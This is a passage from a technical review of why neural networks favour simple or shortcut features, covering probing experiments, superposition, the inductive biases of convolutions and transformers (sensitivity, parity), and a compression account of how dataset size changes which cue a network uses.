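These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may already have encoded birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found better evidence that ordinary training teaches the core feature by training networks without pretraining. Each image combined a 0 or 1, the shortcut, with a second digit, a piece of clothing or a CIFAR-10 photograph, which was the harder feature. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a probe recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When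 the shortcut matched in 100% of them, the networks misclassified every image in which the two features conflicted, but probes could still recover the second digit or the clothing with high accuracy, though not the photographs.

This narrows the disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen. A few images on which the shortcut fails seem to be enough to make a network learn the core feature, probably because the network keeps making errors on them if it relies on the shortcut alone. Without such images, whether the network learns the core feature depends on how much harder it is to learn than the shortcut. Follow-up work by Izmailov and colleagues in 2022, as summarised by Kirichenko and colleagues, found that ordinary training produces features about as useful as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts.

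Later researchers reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that better group balance in the held-out data explained most of the gain, and that retraining did not beat ordinary training when the balance was truly the same. They had first suspected that activations for the training images, but not the held-out images, shrink towards one average per class, which the largest groups dominate. This shrinkage did not appear within a normal length of training. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. The representation can therefore hold both features, but the data for the last layer must still indicate which one to use.

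### Getting networks to learn the ignored photographs

The case where the digits always match the label is still difficult. When *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test, accuracy fell to 48% with randomised digits but stayed at 99.85% with randomised photographs.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got networks to use the photographs by blocking what earlier networks had learned. He trained a four-layer feedforward network in the usual way and split each weight matrix into its singular directions. He stored the three strongest input directions for each matrix as the columns of a matrix $V$, then trained a new network with the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix replaced by

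$$G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

This projection removes any part of an update that lies along a stored direction. He also applied it to the weights, and each round of training added three more directions to the list.

In the first round, swapping the digits between classes made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. In the first layer, the two strongest directions were digit detectors. Later networks used finer and finer details of the digits until little usable signal remained in them, and then used the photographs. Swapping the photographs eventually produced error rates above 60%, so the answers tended to follow the photographs. Training with Muon did not have this effect.

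The method trains new networks to learn the photographs' content from the dataset, which does not show that the original network represented that content. The evidence that it did is weak. Yunis probed the middle layers of five networks at a time and distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones. The early figure suggests that networks which ignored the photographs still carried some information about them. But the probe was nearly as powerful as the networks themselves, so it may have learned part of the distinction itself, and the late figure had a spread of 3.9 points either way.

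Blocking directions also failed to scale to larger image classifiers. Combining networks trained this way gave 30.4% accuracy on a new task, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starts. Yunis suspects that the larger networks rebuilt the same features along other directions.

### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

In all these experiments, the features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. The features were statistically independent, and in most of the experiments the networks computed each one with more than 95% accuracy on new data.

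In the basic experiment, a four-layer feedforward network received 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether four other bits held an odd number of ones. To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of a probe:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

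Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$ with the average subtracted, $f(x)$ is the feature's value, and $W_f$ holds the best-fitting linear weights. $R_f^2$ is the share of the layer's variance that the feature explains.

A layer with two units shows how this share can differ from accuracy. Let the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the activations be $(3e, h)$. A probe can read both features perfectly, but the first unit has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance.

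In the trained networks, the easy feature also explained far more variance than the hard one. Its share of the final variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

Learning order accounts for part of the gap. When the researchers trained the hard feature to convergence before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature through many intermediate steps, and $R_f^2$ does not count the variance from those steps. Counting all the variance that the four relevant bits could explain closed the gap only in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and some of those networks were slightly biased towards the hard feature.

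Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more variance near the output, as did features with more possible values.

There were exceptions. In images of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly even though they also learned colour first. With three objects and two-way labels, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. Adam combined with moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced a slight preference for the hard feature once training had fully converged. The tasks were synthetic and the networks small, but Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues that found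 compatible patterns in ResNets trained on ImageNet.

A network can use a feature that accounts for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues added a vector to the activations along the direction that separated the two values of one feature. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other, except when the vector added along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller vector than reversing the easy one. Likewise, in the two-unit layer, reversing $h$ takes a change of just over 1, while reversing $e$ takes a change of more than 3. Lampinen and colleagues add that such tests cannot rule out a subtler feature whose effect a strong intervention overrides.

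A feature's small share of a representation also does not show how large a representation the network needed to learn it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study learners that receive noisy gradients. A parity of $k$ bits needs only about $k$ units once learned. But for $k$ above 2 and a fixed noise level, discovering it requires an initial representation whose effective width grows with the number of input bits.

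### What principal components and similarity scores miss

Many ways of studying a network start from the directions in which its activations vary most, called principal components. In the layer $(3e, h)$, the first component is the easy feature alone. Lampinen and colleagues plotted the top two components for one network from their basic experiment. The plot showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When they reduced the activations to these two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with four or more components. Someone who studied the plot would conclude that the network computed something much simpler than it did.

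Representational similarity analysis compares two networks, or a network and a brain. It lists the distances between the responses to every pair of inputs in each system, and then correlates the two lists. Take three networks with these activations, where all the features are independent:

- Network A has $(3e, h)$.
- Network B has $(3e, h')$, with a different hard feature.
- Network C has $(3e', h)$, with a different easy feature.

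In network A, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ in $e$, plus 4 if they differ in $h$. Over random pairs of inputs, the correlations between the lists are

$$r_{AB} = \frac{36^2}{36^2+4^2} \approx 0.99, \qquad r_{AC} = \frac{4^2}{36^2+4^2} \approx 0.01$$

Suppose network A shares one feature with network B and one with network C. Its representations can still look almost identical to B's and unrelated to C's. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained on the easy one alone. Lampinen and colleagues later found that two networks that both computed hard features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features.

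Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These autoencoders are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, so high-variance features affect the loss more.

The imbalance can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, with the easy and hard features equally predictive of a new label. The classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature when both were strong predictors, but used both about equally when both were weak. A classifier trained by gradient descent on the layer $(3e, h)$ would also rely mainly on $e$. By the arithmetic of the earlier colour-and-shape example, $h$ would supply only 10% of the score.

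### More features than dimensions

The two-unit layer had one unit per feature. Real networks may represent far more features than they have units, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition. Only $m$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $m$. Features whose directions are only nearly perpendicular interfere with one another.

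In their toy model, a network squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller layer and tries to rebuild it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction assigned to one feature, $b$ is an adjustable offset, and the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily the loss weights an error in feature $i$. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to represent them in. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

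A single dimension is enough to show why. Suppose two features are each active with probability $p$, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ignore the offset. Giving feature 1 the whole dimension and dropping feature 2 costs $I_2\,p/3$ on average. If the two features point in opposite directions instead, the ReLU recovers either one perfectly when it is active alone. When both are active they partly cancel, and each has an error equal to the smaller of the two values. The average cost is then $p^2(I_1+I_2)/6$, so sharing is better than dropping feature 2 if

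$$p < \frac{2I_2}{I_1+I_2}$$

If the two features are equally important, sharing is better whenever they are sometimes inactive. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only when the features are active less than 18% of the time.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five sums before the offset and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative offset can remove the 0.31s. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, their own sums are only 0.19 each, while the sum for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.62. Two or more features are active on only 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, but on 26% at 80% sparsity, where the pentagon's errors outweigh its benefits.

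Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out what happens with thousands of equally important features. If $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the average number active at once, dropping features costs an amount proportional to $k/n$. Storing all of them costs an amount proportional to $\frac{k^2}{nm}\log\frac{n}{k}$ in a layer of width $m$. The two costs are comparable when

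$$m \sim k\log\frac{n}{k}$$

Below roughly this width, trained networks represented some features well and barely represented the others. With 10,000 features, doubling the number active at once from 50 to 100 multiplies the required width by about 1.7.

In the basic version of this experiment, every feature was equally frequent and equally important, so only the random choices of the run could have decided which features the network dropped. When frequencies differed, the network represented the more frequent features first. This is compatible with the finding that sparsity encourages superposition. Sparsity across all the features reduces the loss caused by sharing dimensions, whereas a feature that is rarer than the others adds less to the loss when it is dropped.

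Training does not always find the best arrangement. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the toy experiment with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own direction. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to share directions. Rare features receive few useful updates, and the networks had not trained for long enough. Units that respond to several unrelated features also do not prove that a network has too few dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations produced such units.

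Superposition complicates interventions because pushing the activations along one feature's direction also changes the readings of every feature that overlaps with it. In the pentagon, increasing feature 1 by 1 lowers the sum for feature 3 by 0.81, so if the output changes, either feature could be the cause.

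## What convolution, attention and other architectural choices make easy

A network's architecture determines which parts of the input each unit can combine and which weights must be equal. These constraints rule out some functions, but their more important effect is on how many examples the network needs to learn a feature it can represent.

### Locality and weight sharing

A layer can turn a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels into another 32-by-32 grid of numbers in several ways. In a dense, or fully connected, layer, every output has its own weight for every input. In a locally connected layer, each output receives only the 3-by-3 patch of pixels around it and has its own nine weights. A convolution also uses 3-by-3 patches, but applies the same nine weights to all of them.

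| Layer | Weights (ignoring offsets and image edges) |
|---|---|
| Dense | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
| Locally connected, 3 by 3 | 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 |
| Convolution, 3 by 3 | 9 |

Because a convolution uses the same weights at every position, shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. If the network then averages over all positions, its answer hardly depends on where an object is. The plain network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons classified them by location, which would have been much harder for a convolutional network of this kind to use. Such a network can still easily extract local patterns such as texture, though researchers disagree about how much trained image classifiers rely on them.

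Having fewer weights doesn't fully explain the advantage. A wide enough dense network can compute anything a convolutional network can, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest across positions. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) therefore studied training and traced the difference to a symmetry in it.

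Suppose we apply the same rotation to all the training and test inputs, so that each new number is a mixture of the old pixels. The pictures would look like noise to a person. But a dense network trained with SGD from Gaussian random weights does exactly as well on average, because its first-layer weights can rotate along with the data and their initial distribution is the same in every direction. Such a network therefore cannot exploit the relationship between neighbouring pixels.

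This rotational symmetry can increase the number of training examples a learner needs. For example, each input might be a list of $d$ numbers, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and whose sign is the label. A learner with this symmetry can use only the inner products between inputs. After fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half of all test inputs have their nonzero number in a position that did not appear in training, so their inner product with every training example is zero. The learner cannot distinguish these inputs and gets half of them wrong, so its overall error is at least 25%. A convolution with a filter one number wide, summed over positions, can learn the same task from one example.

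In the main theorem, the inputs are $d$ Gaussian random numbers and the label is

$$\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i \le d/2} x_i^2 - \sum_{i > d/2} x_i^2\right)$$

Any learner with the rotational symmetry needs a number of examples that grows as $d^2$ to get below a certain fixed error, because it must in effect work out which rotated version of the task it has been given, and specifying a rotation takes on the order of $d^2$ numbers. For a two-layer convolutional network, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on $d$.

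Adam breaks the rotational symmetry because it scales each weight's step separately. But shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way still makes no difference to a dense network trained with Adam, and Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap between such learners and convolutional networks. The task is to distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with one pixel between them, in a one-dimensional image of $d$ pixels. Any learner unaffected by the shuffling needs at least $d/10$ examples to reduce its error to 25%. A convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from five examples with probability at least 7/8.

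Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separated the benefits of the two constraints. Their inputs consist of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a faint pattern whose sign is the label, and everything else is noise. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise level, the number of examples needed is:

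| Network | Examples needed | With $k = d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $k^2d$ | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | between $kd$ and $k(k+d)$ | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | at most $k+d$ | 200 |

The last column shows only how the requirements scale. The requirement for a fully connected network includes one factor of $k$ because the network must find the patches, and another because it must learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second.

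Weight sharing helps here because the pattern moves. By contrast, locally connected networks do as well as convolutional ones on the task analysed in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), where the label depends on a few consecutive bits.

### Attention and sensitive functions

A transformer combines information by a different route. At position $i$, an attention head computes a weighted average over the whole input:

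$$b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} V y_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} = 1$$

Here $y_j$ is the list of activations at position $j$, $V$ is a weight matrix, and the network computes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from the activations at positions $i$ and $j$. Distant positions can exchange information as directly as neighbouring ones. But if the attention is spread evenly over $n$ positions, changing one input changes the average by only about $1/n$.

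This makes some functions of bits much easier for transformers than others. The usual measure is average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\,i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Take a majority vote of three bits. No single flip changes the result for 000 or 111, and two flips do for each of the other six inputs, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5. Copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, and the parity of all three bits has a sensitivity of 3. With 101 bits, the figures are about 8 for majority, still 1 for copying, and 101 for parity.

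A network needs little more than the average of its input bits to compute their majority, but the average is a poor starting point for computing parity, because with 100 bits the parity changes every time the average moves by 0.01.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time and updates a memory. On the parity of all 40 bits in a string, LSTMs generalised easily and transformers struggled. On a sparse parity, where only four of the 40 bits counted, transformers learned the function even with 5% to 20% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but scored close to 50% on new strings.

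An LSTM can compute full parity with a one-bit memory that flips whenever a 1 arrives. For sparse parity, it must also find which of 91,390 possible sets of four positions matters. Sparse parity has a sensitivity of only 4, so the result is consistent with a bias toward low-sensitivity functions in transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues found this bias in two other experiments. When they drew every weight uniformly between $-10$ and $10$, transformers computed far less sensitive functions than LSTMs, though the gap was smaller with standard initial weights. Transformers trained to fit random labels also learned less sensitive functions.

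They don't think this preference directly explains the sparse-parity result, and two of their findings count against a general rule. The architectures performed about equally on sparse tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions on film reviews labelled by sentiment.

### What a transformer can express and what it learns

Transformers with ordinary attention can represent parity, so an inability to represent it probably doesn't explain why they struggle to learn it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts that Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer cannot represent parity if it has a fixed number of layers and each attention head picks out a single position. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity with ordinary attention, using layer normalisation to magnify the tiny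 differences between averages, but they could not get gradient descent to find such a solution.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap by the shape of the loss around such solutions. They consider what happens to the output when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. For a transformer that answers $+1$ or $-1$ and is wide compared with its depth, they prove that on very long inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about

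$$\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n}$$

For parity this ratio is 1, no matter how small the disturbance. If every output fell to 0, halfway between the two answers, the squared change would be 1. For majority the ratio shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem sets no such limit.

The magnification that parity requires also magnifies small errors in the weights, which makes the solution fragile. Settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points in weight space. Random initial weights almost never land on one, and gradient descent has to find a very small region.

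In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility grew with length for parity but hardly at all for majority or for copying the first bit. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on a random 10-bit function, using 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the networks computed something less sensitive than the true function, so the low sensitivity was an inductive bias and did not come from the data.

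The theorem describes the loss but not how the parameters change during training. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas positions in most language models can attend only to earlier text.

Transformers learn parity well if they write down intermediate results. After each bit $x_i$, the network outputs the parity so far, $t_i = x_i \oplus t_{i-1}$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Each step depends on only two bits, and solutions stayed robust to small disturbances even on inputs of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that for multiplication and for finding a median, sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length. Such tasks are difficult when the network must compute the answer in a single pass.

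### Noisy features and complex features

Paren compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (a plain feedforward network) on features with adjustable predictivity and availability. Each feature is a string of $d$ bits, and the parity of a randomly chosen half of them gives the label. Increasing $d$ lowers availability because there are more halves the label could depend on. To lower predictivity, Paren flipped one of the relevant bits in a chosen fraction of the examples, so that the feature indicated the wrong label.

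When the features were perfectly predictive and training lasted 10,000 steps, 8,000 examples were enough for both networks to learn the 16-bit parities mentioned earlier. With 80,000 examples, the feedforward network reliably learned features of up to 22 bits, but the transformer did worse than it had with 8,000. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on new strings.

| Training examples | 12 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits | 18 bits, steps scaled to data |
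|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 90.2% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 97.5% | 73.6% | 50.1% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | – | 100% |
| New sample at every step | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% | – |

On 18-bit features, the transformer failed with 2,400 examples because it memorised the strings, reaching 99.3% accuracy on the training set. With 80,000 examples it learned almost nothing in the time available and reached only 50.6% on the training set. When Paren scaled the number of steps so that each example came up about 320 times (last column), the transformer learned the task from 80,000 examples, so the extra data had slowed training without making the task unlearnable.

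The two 18-bit results for 8,000 examples differ by five percentage points after the same number of steps, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

Paren attributes the slowdown to the data's greater diversity, which he suggests makes the gradients noisier, though he hasn't tested this. But diversity can hardly be the reason at 12 bits, because only 4,096 such strings exist. A run that draws a new sample at every step still uses each string about 625 times. A fixed set of 24,000 examples also contains nearly all of them, and the transformer learned from it perfectly. In the fixed set, however, some strings happen to occur much more often than others in every pass. This imbalance can give small groups of bits a slight correlation with the label, which gradient descent can follow. Liu and colleagues, whose work Paren cites, attribute the benefit of small datasets to such sampling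 biases.

The transformer did better at low predictivity because the feedforward network often memorised the misleading examples, while the feedforward network did better at low availability. The same contrast appeared in a dataset with five features, ranging from a 4-bit feature that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached almost 78% accuracy, far more than any feedforward network, but with more data the feedforward networks did better. In a simpler test with two features, both architectures used the better feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples.

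The two models in Paren differed in more than architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and it was trained with dropout and weight decay, which the feedforward network lacked. Dropout and weight decay both discourage memorisation, so they may explain some of the transformer's resistance to noise. The extra weights are less likely to explain its failure on complex features. A feedforward network with about 2,000 weights learned 18-bit parities from new samples, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits.

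### When the noise is in the input

Parity is an unusually favourable case for learning from noisy features. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with some bits flipped at random after the label was computed, then tested them on clean strings.

Training this way may favor the wrong rule. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each recorded bit is wrong 30% of the time. When the recorded bits are 111, the probability that the true bits are also 111 is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. Always answering 0 is therefore the most accurate rule on the noisy data, but a network that learns it will fail on the clean string 111.

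The true rule is also the best rule for noisy data when the function is parity or a majority vote of an odd number of bits. Transformers did well on both, and on sparse majorities with moderate noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But on random functions of five to eight bits, transformers often failed on clean data even though they came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data. For every function sampled, the best rule for noisy data was no more sensitive than the true rule, and it was usually less sensitive. Paren's finding that transformers resist noise may therefore not extend to features other than parity.

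Any learner that minimises error on the noisy data would make the same mistakes, so these failures don't by themselves demonstrate a simplicity bias. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues built a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule, while LSTMs memorised the training set. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this term as doing the opposite.) The term worked only in a narrow range of strengths, and it usually failed on another function where the simpler rule was clearly more accurate than the true one on the noisy data.

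### Whether the differences survive scale

Vision transformers apply attention to images by cutting each one into patches and treating the patches like words. Because they have less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, they initially did worse when trained on ImageNet alone, but larger datasets removed this disadvantage. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that after pretraining on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids that began with convolutional layers did slightly better at small compute budgets, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

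Two comparisons suggest that convolutional networks can match vision transformers even after both are pretrained on large datasets. They cast doubt on many researchers' earlier conclusion that built-in assumptions about images help when data are scarce but become a handicap when data are plentiful. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), a modernised convolutional network did as well as or better than Swin transformers of similar size after large-scale pretraining. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best model reached 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. They estimate that vision transformers with reported accuracies of 90.2% and 90.3% would need 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same hardware. The transformers had used a slightly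 different dataset, so the comparison is approximate.

Networks with equal accuracy on ImageNet can use different features. Chang and colleagues compared how strongly image models respond to the coarse, low-frequency parts of a picture and to the fine, high-frequency parts, using versions of CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained to match images with captions. After fine-tuning, the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency response was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the deeper ResNet-101. The transformer favoured coarse features most, but the two ResNets differed from each other by a larger factor than the transformer and ResNet-50 did, so the type of architecture explains only part of the variation.

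Smaller design choices, such as patch size, also bias pretrained models. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared two versions of Chronos-Bolt, a transformer that forecasts series such as electricity demand. One processed the series one value at a time and the other in patches of 16. Given a signal made of a slow wave and a fast one, the version with 16-value patches largely failed to predict the fast wave. Its attention was mostly aligned with the directions that encoded slow patterns. This bias helps when fast variation is noise, but it harms forecasts of chaotic systems, where fast variation affects what happens next.

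For text, Hahn and Rofin's theorem suggests that making a transformer wider will not remove its difficulty with sensitive functions. The lower bound on fragility gets slightly stronger as width increases, and it applies at the proportions of real language models, such as 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Having the model write out intermediate steps does remove the difficulty, because computation then grows with input length.

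## How the amount and mix of training data change the features learned

When two cues always agree, more training data provides no evidence for choosing one over the other, but most real cues sometimes disagree. When a shortcut is usually right but a harder-to-learn feature is right more often, the size of the dataset affects which one a network learns to use.

### Learning as compression

Goldblum and colleagues counted the bits needed to write down a trained network and, with its help, the labels. Marty and colleagues turn the same kind of total into a theory of which rule a network learns. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected total in bits is

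$$J(p,N) = L(p) + N\,\ell(p)$$

The theory predicts that a network trained on $N$ examples will learn the rule $p$ with the smallest total $L(p) + N\ell(p)$, where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $\ell(p)$ is the average number of bits still needed to record each label once the rule is known.

Suppose a simple cue costs 100 bits to describe and loses 0.5 bits per example, while a complex one costs 5,000 bits and loses 0.1. The totals are equal when

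$$100 + 0.5N = 5000 + 0.1N, \qquad N = \frac{4900}{0.4} = 12{,}250$$

Now add a third rule that costs 50,000 bits and loses only 0.02 per example.

| Training examples | Simple cue | Complex cue | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,020 |
| 12,250 | 6,225 | 6,225 | 50,245 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 15,000 | 52,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 105,000 | 70,000 |

In the cow photographs, the simple cue might be grass and the complex cue might be the animal's shape. The third rule might be to recognise each farm by its fences and recall which animals live there. That rule is the most accurate of the three on the training farms but useless on a new farm. Increasing the training set to 12,250 examples therefore removes the shortcut, but increasing it to 562,500 introduces a different unreliable feature, so the network uses shape only between those two sizes.

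In the formula, a preference for one cue can come from the procedure's inductive bias, through $L(p)$, or from the evidence in the data, through $\ell(p)$. If two cues predict the label equally well, their lines never cross, and the cue with the smaller $L(p)$ is preferred at every $N$. This is consistent with the finding that networks ignored the photographs joined to digits.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

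To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, as in Colored MNIST. The images came from two "environments". In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. In the first experiment, a quarter of the images came from one environment and the rest from the other, so predicting from colour alone was right 75% of the time, with a loss of about 0.81 bits per image, while predicting from the digit's shape was always right.

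The second experiment used equal numbers of images from each environment, which made colour uninformative by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape matched the label only 85% of the time. The last column of pixels in each image held a watermark, one of 50 random patterns for that environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify which colour code applied and predict the label from the colour without error.

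Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so the researchers estimated $L(p)$ from how quickly a network learned each cue. They shuffled the other cues, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and added up the extra loss on new examples compared with a fully trained network. A rule is "simple" by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

They then trained small feedforward networks with all the cues in place, and measured the networks' reliance on each cue by shuffling that cue alone among the test images. In the first experiment, reliance moved from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks came to rely on the watermarks. Across all versions of the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less predictive caused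 the first switch to happen at a smaller dataset size, and adding watermark patterns caused the second to happen at a larger one.

The match is very close, but it explains less than it seems to. Learning speed was measured by training the same kind of network on each cue separately. The experiment shows that this speed predicts which cue a network relies on when the cues compete, but it doesn't explain why a network needs more examples to learn shape than colour.

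The theory also considers only rules that use separate sets of features, so it predicts abrupt switches, whereas the real networks changed gradually and used a mixture along the way. And it assumes that training finds the best rule for the data, which may not happen in a fixed number of steps, as with Paren's transformer, which learned less from 80,000 examples than from 8,000. Each cost estimate requires training many networks from scratch, so the tests used only small networks and toy images.

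### Representing a feature before preferring it

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes useful rules shorter to describe, so a network can adopt them after fewer fine-tuning examples. An older experiment on language models, *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), found something similar. The researchers pretrained RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They kept three models for each amount of text and added the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

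They fine-tuned each model to classify sentences in which a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", agreed with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 tasks. The test sentences came from different templates, and in them the two features disagreed. The score was the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, from 1 for a model that always followed it to −1 for one that always followed the surface feature.

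Most models did almost perfectly in control tasks with only one informative feature. The exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. One of these was the difference between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep", where "eager" describes Sue but "likely" does not.

However, when both features matched the labels, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, and even that model often didn't.

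Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones where the features conflicted and the label matched the linguistic feature.

| Words in pretraining | Share of conflicting sentences at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never completely, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
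| About 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% |

So a model pretrained on more text stopped using the surface rule after seeing fewer exceptions to it. In terms of the compression theory, pretraining had reduced the number of bits needed to encode the linguistic rule.

The amount of text wasn't the only difference between the models, though. The researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets, and the public RoBERTa had also trained on news and web pages. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words, and none on an amount between 1 billion and 30 billion. Results also varied greatly by surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length, even with no conflicting examples, but strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters.

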